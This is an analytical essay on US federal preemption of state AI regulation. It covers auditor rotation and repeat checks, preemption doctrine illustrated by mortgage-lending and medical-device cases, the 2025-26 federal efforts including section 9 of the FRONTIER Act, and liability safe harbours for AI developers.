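Rotation is a milder remedy. If developers had to change IVOs every three years, each IVO would have less future business to protect, and its successor could discover what it had missed. American law already requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. With very few qualified IVOs, however, two might exchange clients, and each would have a reason not to embarrass the other. A new IVO would also understand the developer's systems least just after taking over.

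The Under Secretary could arrange repeat checks without any change to the bill, by using the extra assessments in section 5(h) to have a different IVO reproduce the first one's findings. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any, or to choose at random which reports to repeat. If five developers each received two reports a year, repeating a random fifth of the reports, the same share as in Gujarat, would mean two extra assessments a year. The Under Secretary would also need to check that the two IVOs didn't use the same subcontractor, since IVOs may pass parts of their work to specialists and the field is small.

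A second assessment of an AI model is harder to interpret than a second pollution reading, because two honest experts can disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Officials would learn more by having the second IVO run the same tests on the same model and compare the records. They could also plant a flaw in a model, give that model to every IVO, and count how many find the flaw. Bova and colleagues recommend tracking how often private regulators detect unsafe behaviour, and planted flaws would let officials estimate that rate without waiting for a real failure.

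## What preemption does to consumer protection

Even if a company's auditor is lenient, a state attorney general or a jury may still hold the company accountable under state law. Federal law can take away that power by overriding the state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme when it conflicts with state law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains how courts decide whether the two conflict.

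Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. For example, the federal meat inspection law bars states from imposing requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court applied that clause to strike down California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

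Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not state explicitly. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states can't add their own rules. Nuclear safety and locomotive equipment are examples. Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The Supreme Court has sometimes held that obeying both laws was impossible even though the company could have avoided the conflict by withdrawing its product.

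A savings clause lists state laws that a federal statute leaves in place, but it may protect less than it seems to. Under the savings clause in the federal car safety law, a carmaker that meets federal standards can still be liable under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued Honda. The Supreme Court agreed that, because of the savings clause, the statute didn't expressly preempt her claim, but blocked it anyway because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

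Small differences in wording can also decide a case. When Congress overrides state "requirements", courts normally read that word to include the duties that juries enforce in lawsuits. But when Congress overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, the Supreme Court read that phrase to cover only statutes and regulations, so injured boaters could still sue.

### The same state rule under a floor and a ceiling

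Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets states be stricter, while ceiling preemption bars states from going beyond the federal standard. Suppose federal law gives a company 30 days to warn its customers after it learns that its AI health adviser has been recommending dangerous doses of medicine. One state allows only 3 days, lets its attorney general sue for fines, and lets injured patients sue for damages. Another state allows 60 days.

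Either kind of preemption overrides the 60-day rule. A floor leaves the 3-day rule in place, but a ceiling gives the company 30 days everywhere. If 100 people a day in the stricter state follow the bad advice until the warning comes, 300 people will follow it under the floor and 3,000 under the ceiling.

| State institution | Floor | Ceiling | Ceiling that saves injury lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
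| Legislature | Can shorten the 30 days but not extend them | Can copy the 30-day rule but not change it | Can copy the 30-day rule but not change it |
| Attorney general | Can enforce the 3-day rule | Can enforce a state copy of the 30-day rule, or the federal rule if Congress permits | Can enforce a state copy of the 30-day rule, or the federal rule if Congress permits |
| Jury | Can award damages for a warning after 3 days | Can award damages only for a warning after 30 days, if state law provides for them | Can decide that a careful company would have warned patients sooner |

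A state can sometimes keep a copy of the federal rule, because the Supreme Court has interpreted two statutes that bar state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones as allowing identical requirements. The state can then offer injured people damages even if federal law offers none. Congress could instead override all state law on AI health advice. If it did so without setting its own deadline, the company wouldn't have to warn anybody.

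### One rule-maker or fifty

Critics of ceilings worry that a company would have to influence fewer officials. An industry that gets the federal rule weakened still faces fifty legislatures that can pass stricter ones if the rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. A ceiling also blocks state attorneys general who might sue when a federal agency is too friendly with the industry. And it keeps states from trying stricter rules, whose effects would show that the federal rule is weak.

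State laws can also force Congress to act. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, argues that state regulation makes Congress more honest and accountable. Businesses that dislike state laws have to ask Congress for a national law, and their opponents can then argue about what it should contain.

Another argument for uniformity is that it protects competition, because each additional state law adds a fixed cost that burdens small companies most. If complying with each state's law costs $100,000 a year, replacing fifty state laws with one national law that costs the same would save a company that sells in every state $4.9 million a year. This argument is weaker where state laws exempt small companies, as the main state laws on advanced AI do for their heavier duties.

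State laws can also contradict each other. One state might require a company to keep customers' conversations for investigators, while another requires the company to delete them. Even when state laws don't conflict, a large state can set policy for the whole country, because a company that can't cheaply produce two versions of a product will build the one that the strictest large state requires. Customers elsewhere never voted for that state's legislators. Supporters of preemption add that federal agencies have more expertise than juries and elected state judges.

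States can be captured too. In 1889, local butchers asked twenty legislatures for inspection laws that would have kept out Chicago beef, and a federal ceiling could have blocked those laws. States also override their own cities. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, identified eight states whose laws against predatory lending covered no more mortgages than federal law already did. Several of those legislatures passed their laws to override stricter city or county rules.

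### National banks and predatory lending

Mortgages are an unusually good test of these arguments because, after 2004, state law bound some lenders but not their competitors in the same town. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws. These laws restricted terms such as prepayment penalties, fees for paying off a loan early that can trap borrowers in expensive loans. Many also made lenders check whether the borrower could afford the payments. A 1994 federal law had similar aims, but its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

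In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. Its rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), overrode state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's federal powers. State laws on contracts, injuries, crime, debt collection, taxes and zoning generally still applied.

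The OCC replaced the state laws with two prohibitions of its own. It barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on the foreclosure value of the borrower's property, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. It also banned unfair and deceptive practices. Consumer groups wanted it to prohibit specific practices as well.

The OCC received about 2,600 comments on its proposal. Banks argued that they had to design a different product for each state or stop offering some products in some states, and many wanted the OCC to declare that federal law occupied the whole field. State attorneys general and bank supervisors said the agency had no authority to adopt the rule. Like the banks, many opponents were businesses with a market to protect. About 85 percent of the opposing comments came from estate agents and others in the property business, who feared that banks would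 enter it without state licences.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the rule changed. *OCC Preemption Rules No Threat to Consumer Protection* (2004) defended it as clarifying the ordinary test for conflict preemption. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth (2004) argued that the OCC had exceeded its authority. He disclosed in Senate testimony that he had advised state bank regulators for more than twenty years.

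### A regulator that lives on fees

The OCC gets about 96 percent of its funding from fees on the banks and savings associations it supervises, and none from Congress. An American bank can choose a national or a state charter, so exempting national banks from state law could bring the OCC more banks and more fees. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched to national charters in 2004.

Congress's investigative office, the GAO, confirmed that losing or gaining a large bank can affect a regulator's budget. State regulators have the same incentive because they also depend on fees. But fewer than 2 percent of banks switched between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004, and most of those switches resulted from mergers. The GAO found it hard to isolate any effect of the preemption rules, since a bank's size and business plans also influence its choice of charter.

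The OCC's dependence on fees therefore gave it a motive to please banks, but doesn't prove that fees caused the rule.

### What happened to the loans

Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. Most borrowers had weak credit or incomplete paperwork. The researchers counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, in states with and without strong laws. They adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other differences.

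Before the rule, a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan, which replaces a borrower's existing mortgage with a new one at a fixed interest rate, had 35 percent lower odds of default in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterwards, the odds were only 14 percent lower. The ratio of the odds in states with strong laws to those in other states therefore rose from about 0.65 to 0.86, an increase of about 32 percent.

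But some of that increase would have happened anyway, because lending standards were falling across the market. Ding and colleagues estimated how much from the independent companies in the same states, whose corresponding increase works out at roughly 10 percent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves an increase of about 20 percent, which the researchers attributed to preemption.

They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing and none on loans for buying a home. The state laws were weaker for home purchases, which could explain why they found no effect there, but not why the two kinds of refinancing differed. The journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), instead reported that the results were most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing. Both versions link preemption to riskier refinancing, but the change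 makes it unwise to rely on the 20 percent figure.

The sample is also limited to loans that were still active in December 2006, so it misses borrowers who had already lost their homes or paid off their loans. It omits loans that lenders kept instead of selling, and nearly a quarter of the original data came from California.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used a larger sample of nearly 7 million loans. They compared lenders in the same county and month, so a local housing boom could not explain the differences. In states with strong laws, national banks became about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty. About 30 percent of all loans in the sample had one. National banks also became 10 percent more likely to make loans that state law would have prohibited, but less likely to make interest-only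 loans, which the state laws had never banned. This pattern is consistent with the banks responding to the end of the state restrictions.

National banks also began lending to people with weaker credit. Their borrowers' credit scores fell about 40 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers. When Di Maggio and colleagues added states without strong laws to the comparison, the fall was about 10 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

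Lenders that still had to obey state law also changed what they sold. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors made more adjustable-rate and interest-only loans, and more loans that postponed repayment of principal. They obeyed state law, but their loans became 3.5 percent more likely to default. This didn't happen where national banks had little market share. The subprime lender New Century had warned its investors that national banks exempt from state laws might take its customers. The published study, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), also reports that the competing lenders attracted borrowers to these loans with low introductory rates.

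The earlier study by Ding and colleagues used independent mortgage companies to estimate what would have happened without preemption. If preemption made those companies' loans riskier too, the study underestimates preemption's total effect.

Neither study measured the benefit to people who could borrow only because of the rule and who repaid their loans. Preemption explains only part of the mortgage crisis. In states with strong laws, federally exempt lenders made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004, though their share reached 46 percent by 2007. Independent companies, which were subject to state law, had higher default rates than national banks throughout the period.

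The studies suggest that state laws had protected borrowers and that the federal standards protected them less well. This is evidence for Carpenter and Moss's test of capture that the rule itself could not provide. There is also evidence that the industry sought preemption. National City Bank asked the OCC to exempt it from Georgia's lending law, the OCC did so in August 2003, and banks then supported the general rule. There is still no proof that the banks' efforts caused the OCC to adopt that rule.

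Researchers could detect the harm only because states had different laws and lenders had different regulators. If Congress had imposed a ceiling on every lender in 1999, researchers would have had no stricter rule to compare it with.

### Who may enforce the law against a bank

A companion rule of 2004 reserved nearly all enforcement against national banks to the OCC, even where state law still applied. In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records because he suspected racial discrimination. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him.

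The Supreme Court decided the case in 2009 as *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*, named for Spitzer's successor. It ruled five to four that a state attorney general can sue a national bank for breaking a state law that federal law hasn't overridden, but can't demand the bank's records on his own authority, as a bank supervisor could. States regained the power to punish misconduct but not to look for it routinely, and only after the housing market had collapsed.

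Congress narrowed preemption the following year in the Dodd-Frank Act. National banks can now ignore a state consumer finance law only if it discriminates against them, prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers, or is overridden by another federal statute. The OCC must decide case by case, with substantial evidence. Banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules set a minimum that states can exceed, and allowed state attorneys general to enforce those rules against national banks.

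The OCC and the states still disagree about the limits of preemption. In 2026 the OCC declared that federal law overrides an Illinois law on the fees banks collect when customers pay by card. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that supports the Illinois law, noted that a district court had already rejected the OCC's argument and that an appeal was pending. The CSBS, which represents state bank supervisors, objected that the OCC's accompanying rule was so broad it might conflict with unrelated state laws.

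Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, argues that preemption helps small banks. ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes him as saying that it "is not a big bank versus small bank thing", because technology lets community banks find customers beyond their own area. He is right about a small bank that lends in ten states and would otherwise have to follow ten sets of rules, but a small bank that lends in only one state would gain much less.

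### Medical devices and drugs

Bank preemption mostly concerned legislatures and attorneys general. For medical products, the main dispute is whether Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval should prevent injured patients from suing.

Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. Congress had barred states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that state requirements include the duties juries enforce, and it blocked Riegel's lawsuit by eight votes to one.

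Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. A Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate, although the FDA had approved it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had never passed an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

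The two decisions contain strong arguments for opposite policies. In *Riegel*, Justice Scalia wrote that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it helped. If juries punish a design that saves more people than it harms, manufacturers may withdraw it. In *Wyeth*, Justice Stevens wrote that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did. Lawsuits can uncover dangers that appear only after approval and give companies a reason to report them quickly.

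One way to reconcile these arguments is to give a company more protection from lawsuits when the federal review was more thorough. The Court had already done something similar in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which involved a pacemaker that the FDA had let onto the market because it resembled an existing one. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average and did not establish that a device was safe, so the Court allowed the lawsuit.

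But preemption doesn't always depend on how well the regulator reviewed the product. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court blocked claims over warnings on generic drugs because their makers must copy the brand-name label. The makers could have asked the FDA to change the label, but the Court didn't consider that enough to let the claims proceed. As a result, whether a patient could sue over an inadequate warning might depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

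### Where uniform rules have worked

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of successful national safety rules. An airliner can cross ten states in an afternoon, and its pilots couldn't safely change procedures at each border. The FAA sets common standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airliner had an accident that killed more than one person.

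This record doesn't prove that states would have done worse, because no state ran a competing system. Aviation also has safeguards that many industries lack. Crashes are hard to hide, airlines lose customers after them, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them independently of the FAA. The 737 MAX shows the danger of a manufacturer influencing the only agency that can refuse approval.

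Congress preserved other legal remedies in the federal aviation statute, so federal approval is not a complete defence. People injured in crashes can generally still bring claims under state law. Families of those killed in the two 737 MAX crashes sued Boeing, and in 2021 the company accepted liability for the second crash.

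## The attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress, the White House and federal agencies tried to limit what states could do about AI. Only Congress could override state laws directly, by passing a statute, and it had not done so by December 2026. Other federal measures had less legal force but could still put pressure on states.

### The moratorium and the executive order

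Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the first attempt, a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, with no federal safety rules in return. Republicans put a version into a large budget bill. Alan Butler, head of the privacy and civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that this version would have taken funding away from states that kept enforcing AI rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

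President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal programme that extends broadband access.

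An executive order directs federal officials but can't override a state law, because the Constitution gives priority to federal law and a president's preference for a single standard isn't law. The task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. Butler concluded that the administration could not block the states through an order alone. Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom likewise argued, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise. The threat to broadband money could work even against a valid law, because a state might drop the law to keep a grant.

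The administration also lobbied state legislators. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans. The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then ran for the state senate and beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, so opposing the White House on this issue evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

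On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework. As Ben Lennett explains in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026), it asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to let states keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and relied instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose amendment had removed the ten-year moratorium, proposed her own bill, which combined preemption with protections for children, creative workers and conservative speech.

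### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado is the clearest case so far in which a state weakened its AI law under federal pressure. It partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because an AI company acted to defeat the law and the state then reduced the duties in it. But the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025, before either lawsuit, so Colorado had doubts of its own. Someone alleging capture would have to show that the lawsuits changed the outcome and that the public lost more from the missing tests than it gained from a simpler law.

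On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Taken alone, that wording hardly goes beyond the ordinary rule that federal law prevails in a conflict. The FTC would have to show that its general powers over business amount to such a scheme and that a state AI law conflicts with it.

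An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but a court doesn't have to agree. The bank regulator's 2004 exemption for national banks was stronger because it was a binding regulation issued under banking statutes. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Even so, a company sued under a state AI law could cite the statement in its defence, and a cautious legislature might weaken a bill to avoid the expense of a lawsuit.

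### The three-year freeze

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have left in force general state laws and state rules on what happens once a model is in use.

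A model's development is often hard to separate from its use. California's SB 942 requires companies to mark AI-generated content. The mark appears when somebody uses the system, but the developer may have to build that feature in beforehand. Trahan's office said the draft would override parts of SB 942. It also listed AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning federal rules would replace them.

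Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that it turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A coalition in Trahan's state that included Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center asked her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

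Opposition also came from the right. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", Broadband Breakfast reports. Their fear is reasonable because the line between development and use is unclear. Even a state that wins in court has to pay for its defence, and its law may be suspended during the case.

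### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

1. Risk transparency, which covers what developers disclose about how they manage catastrophic risks, the results of their tests for those risks, and features of a model that bear on them.
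2. Outside verification of developers' work on catastrophic risks. This includes state audits, certificates and registration, and any duty to give examiners access to a model.
3. Reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, and about other events that bear on its potential to cause catastrophic harm.

The savings clauses preserve four kinds of state law. States may enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. They may also regulate businesses and people who use or deploy AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, as long as they impose no duties on developers over how models are developed, trained, evaluated or released. The clauses also preserve laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI, and states' control over their own purchases and use of AI.

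A state law also survives if it falls outside the three areas, even if no savings clause mentions it. For example, a state might require a company to test its chatbot for racial bias before release. The savings clause for deployers wouldn't protect that rule, because the rule imposes an evaluation duty on a developer. But section 9 wouldn't override it, because bias testing doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

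Reports differ over how long the preemption would last. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, at a conference in December, criticised the bill's three-year preemption period, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in the June draft. The July text has no expiry date for section 9 or for the act as a whole, so preemption would last until Congress changed the law. The bill would take fewer powers from the states than the draft, but with no time limit. If a state found in year five that the federal audits were weak, it still could not require better ones.

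The word "new" is one of two in section 9 that could cause years of litigation. It might mean duties that a state creates after the act becomes law, in which case California could keep its existing safety law, or duties that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could keep only a law that matches them. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and section 9 stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Both points suggest that the sponsors meant to override existing laws. If so, deleting "new" would make that clearer.

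The other word, "developer", extends section 9's protection to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whereas most of the act applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This probably matters little in the first two areas, because the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model. States could therefore still make smaller developers disclose or audit other risks. The incident reporting area is wider, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones.

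A state might require AI developers to report within three days when a model that advises patients about medicine recommends a dangerous dose. A small company that trained its own model for this purpose wouldn't have to report the error to the federal government, because its model is too small. Yet it could argue that section 9 also prevents the state from requiring a report, which would leave it with no duty to tell anyone. A court might reject the argument because the heading refers to "frontier AI incident reporting". Congress could rule it out by replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model" in that paragraph.

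### Five state laws under section 9

| State law | Main duty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report incidents | Preempted, if its duties count as "new" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosures, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Preempted, with less room for argument about the audits |
| California AB 2013 | Publish summaries of training data | Disputed |
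| California SB 942 | Mark AI-generated content | Saved, because it is outside the three areas |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement law | Give notices about AI | Saved, because it is outside the three areas |

The California and Illinois safety laws are the easiest to classify because their subjects closely match section 9 and the sponsors named them as targets. California could argue that SB 53 was in force before Congress acted. That argument would be harder for Illinois to make about its audits if the federal act took effect before 2028, because no developer would yet have had to pay for one. SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive in either case because section 9 doesn't mention whistleblowers.

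It is harder to tell whether Section 9 covers AB 2013, because the section applies to disclosure about a model's training only where the disclosure "relates to" catastrophic risks. A summary of training data mostly interests authors, artists and people worried about privacy. But if it shows that a model trained on thousands of virology papers, it could also help an outsider judge whether the model might assist with a biological weapon. A developer that wanted to keep its data secret could use that connection to argue that Section 9 applies. The state has the better argument, because almost any fact about a model could bear on its dangers, so the developer's reading would leave the limit with very little meaning.

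The June draft would have overridden AB 2013 and parts of SB 942. The July text leaves SB 942 alone and gives AB 2013 a good chance of survival. The consumer group Public Knowledge had criticised the draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

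Lawsuits by injured people against developers would probably survive as well. Negligence law applies to everybody, so the savings clause for general laws should cover it. But that clause limits only section 9, so a company could still argue, as in the Honda airbag case, that a jury's verdict conflicts with the purposes of the rest of the act. The argument would be weaker here, because the act tells officials to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, whereas car regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice. Congress could settle the point by stating in the act that compliance is not a defence to an injury claim.

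### Who decides which law is more protective?

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9 into a floor. State laws "more protective" than the federal act would remain in force, while weaker ones would be overridden. This would address Carson's complaint about the draft and preserve most state safety laws, but someone would have to compare each of them with the federal act.

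Utah's HB 286 shows why that is difficult. It would have given large developers 15 days to report a safety incident to a state office, while the FRONTIER Act sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reports to the federal government. But Utah officials would receive the federal report only if their attorney general opted into the federal system. The Utah bill would also have let whistleblowers sue and required companies with popular chatbots to publish child-protection plans.

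A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. If it compared them as a whole, a generous whistleblower provision might make up for a slow reporting deadline, and judges would have to decide how many days of delay a right to sue offsets. Comparing one duty at a time is easier. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace Utah's 15 days, and the other provisions would be unaffected. But companies would then have to obey the strictest version of every duty, a combination that no legislature had voted for.

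People who agree about a rule's aim sometimes disagree about which version protects the public better. A state might require developers to publish their biological-weapons tests in full, while the federal act lets them redact details that could endanger public safety. Publication would help independent scientists find careless testing, but it might also help somebody build a weapon, so a developer could dispute the state's claim that its law is more protective.

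Who makes these decisions also affects the risk of capture. A state would nearly always find its own law more protective. Federal courts are harder to lobby, but they are slow, and courts in different regions might rule differently on the same kind of law. The Under Secretary could decide quickly and for the whole country, but AI companies would then have a single official to persuade. Congress used that arrangement in the 2010 banking reforms, which let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law gives consumers greater protection.

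Butler suggested a simpler test at the December conference. Congress would match the strongest state protections, and courts would use ordinary conflict preemption when state and federal rules directly disagreed. The federal 72-hour reporting deadline and Utah's 15-day deadline could then both stand, because a developer could send Utah the same report it sent the federal government, and nobody would have to rank the two laws. Weaker state laws would also survive, but they would add only some duplicate paperwork because the federal minimum would apply anyway.

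### The case for a single rulebook

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, makes the main economic argument for preemption. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate.

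More than nine tenths of the saving therefore depends on how much state laws slow the spread of AI. If preemption produced only half the extra revenue that Wagener expects, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If companies would have adopted AI at the same rate without preemption, it would fall to about $39 billion. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it doesn't show whether consumers would be better off. A state law that prevented fraud could benefit them greatly without raising tax revenue.

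Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a better measure of the burden on companies than the number of bills, although companies may also spend money fighting or preparing for bills that fail. Most of the benefits that CCIA expects would need much broader preemption than the FRONTIER Act provides, because Section 9 leaves in place most state laws on how businesses use AI. Those laws are the most likely to affect how quickly ordinary businesses adopt it.

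Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said at the conference that some state laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information a service could use to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. The conflict over age checks is a real problem, but section 9 wouldn't solve it, because one of its savings clauses expressly preserves state age-verification rules.

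The argument about small businesses is also weak for the laws that section 9 does override, because those laws place their heavier duties on large developers. A national rule on chatbots, privacy or automated hiring might help small companies much more, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't contain one.

EPIC disputes the premise. In his 2025 article, Butler wrote that there was no evidence AI companies couldn't comply with existing laws, and that they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that year. His point about compliance is stronger than the one about money, because political spending shows that companies want to influence legislation, but they might spend as much to stop bad state laws as good ones. Connecticut offers some support for his view that companies can make themselves heard in the states, though they don't always win. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill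 there, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it.

Fiefia defended the states as laboratories whose experiments Congress could learn from. The mortgage studies relied on that kind of variation between states. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, much as Section 9 does. This fits awkwardly with his plan to bring back HB 286, which deals with catastrophic risks, in the next session. But a state lawmaker can reasonably favor federal control of those risks and still pursue a state bill if Congress has yet to act, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

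The industry's support for one national standard is therefore not the same as support for this bill. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act in July, and CCIA was not among them. Under a floor, companies would take on the federal duties without escaping stricter state laws. Backing the bill on those terms would be much better evidence that a trade group wanted strong rules than backing it only with a ceiling.

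### Protection from lawsuits

A legislature can also weaken state protection without changing the rules that states write for AI companies. It can create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets a condition such as certification. The state's negligence law remains in force, but an injured person can no longer use it against a company that qualifies.

Under the original version of California's SB 813, from 2025, a developer could have its model certified by a private body and then use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance is narrower. It would protect developers that opted in to certification from liability when their customers misused a model. A victim could presumably still sue over harm that the developer caused without any misuse.

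Ball's distinction makes some sense, since a developer can't supervise every customer. But preventing misuse is a main purpose of safety work on advanced models. If a developer left out an inexpensive safeguard and a criminal then used its model to attack a hospital, the attack would be customer misuse, but it would also result from the developer's carelessness. The developer would no longer fear a lawsuit over the missing safeguard, so the certifier would have to catch it.

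Supporters of liability often argue that it is less of a barrier to newcomers than audits are, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, while damages grow with the harm a company does. For example, if certification costs $5 million a year and every million users bring expected damages of $500,000 a year, a company with one million users would expect to pay ten times as much for certification as for damages.

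| | Large developer, 100 million users | Small developer, 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without certification | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of certification | $5 million | $5 million |
| Yearly gain from exchanging liability for certification | $45 million | A loss of $4.5 million |

In cases of everyday harm, the figures support the argument. They also show that a safe harbour would favour the large developer, even if the law offered both companies the same terms. The large developer would buy a certificate and stop paying damages, while the small one would stay liable because certification costs ten times as much as its expected lawsuits.

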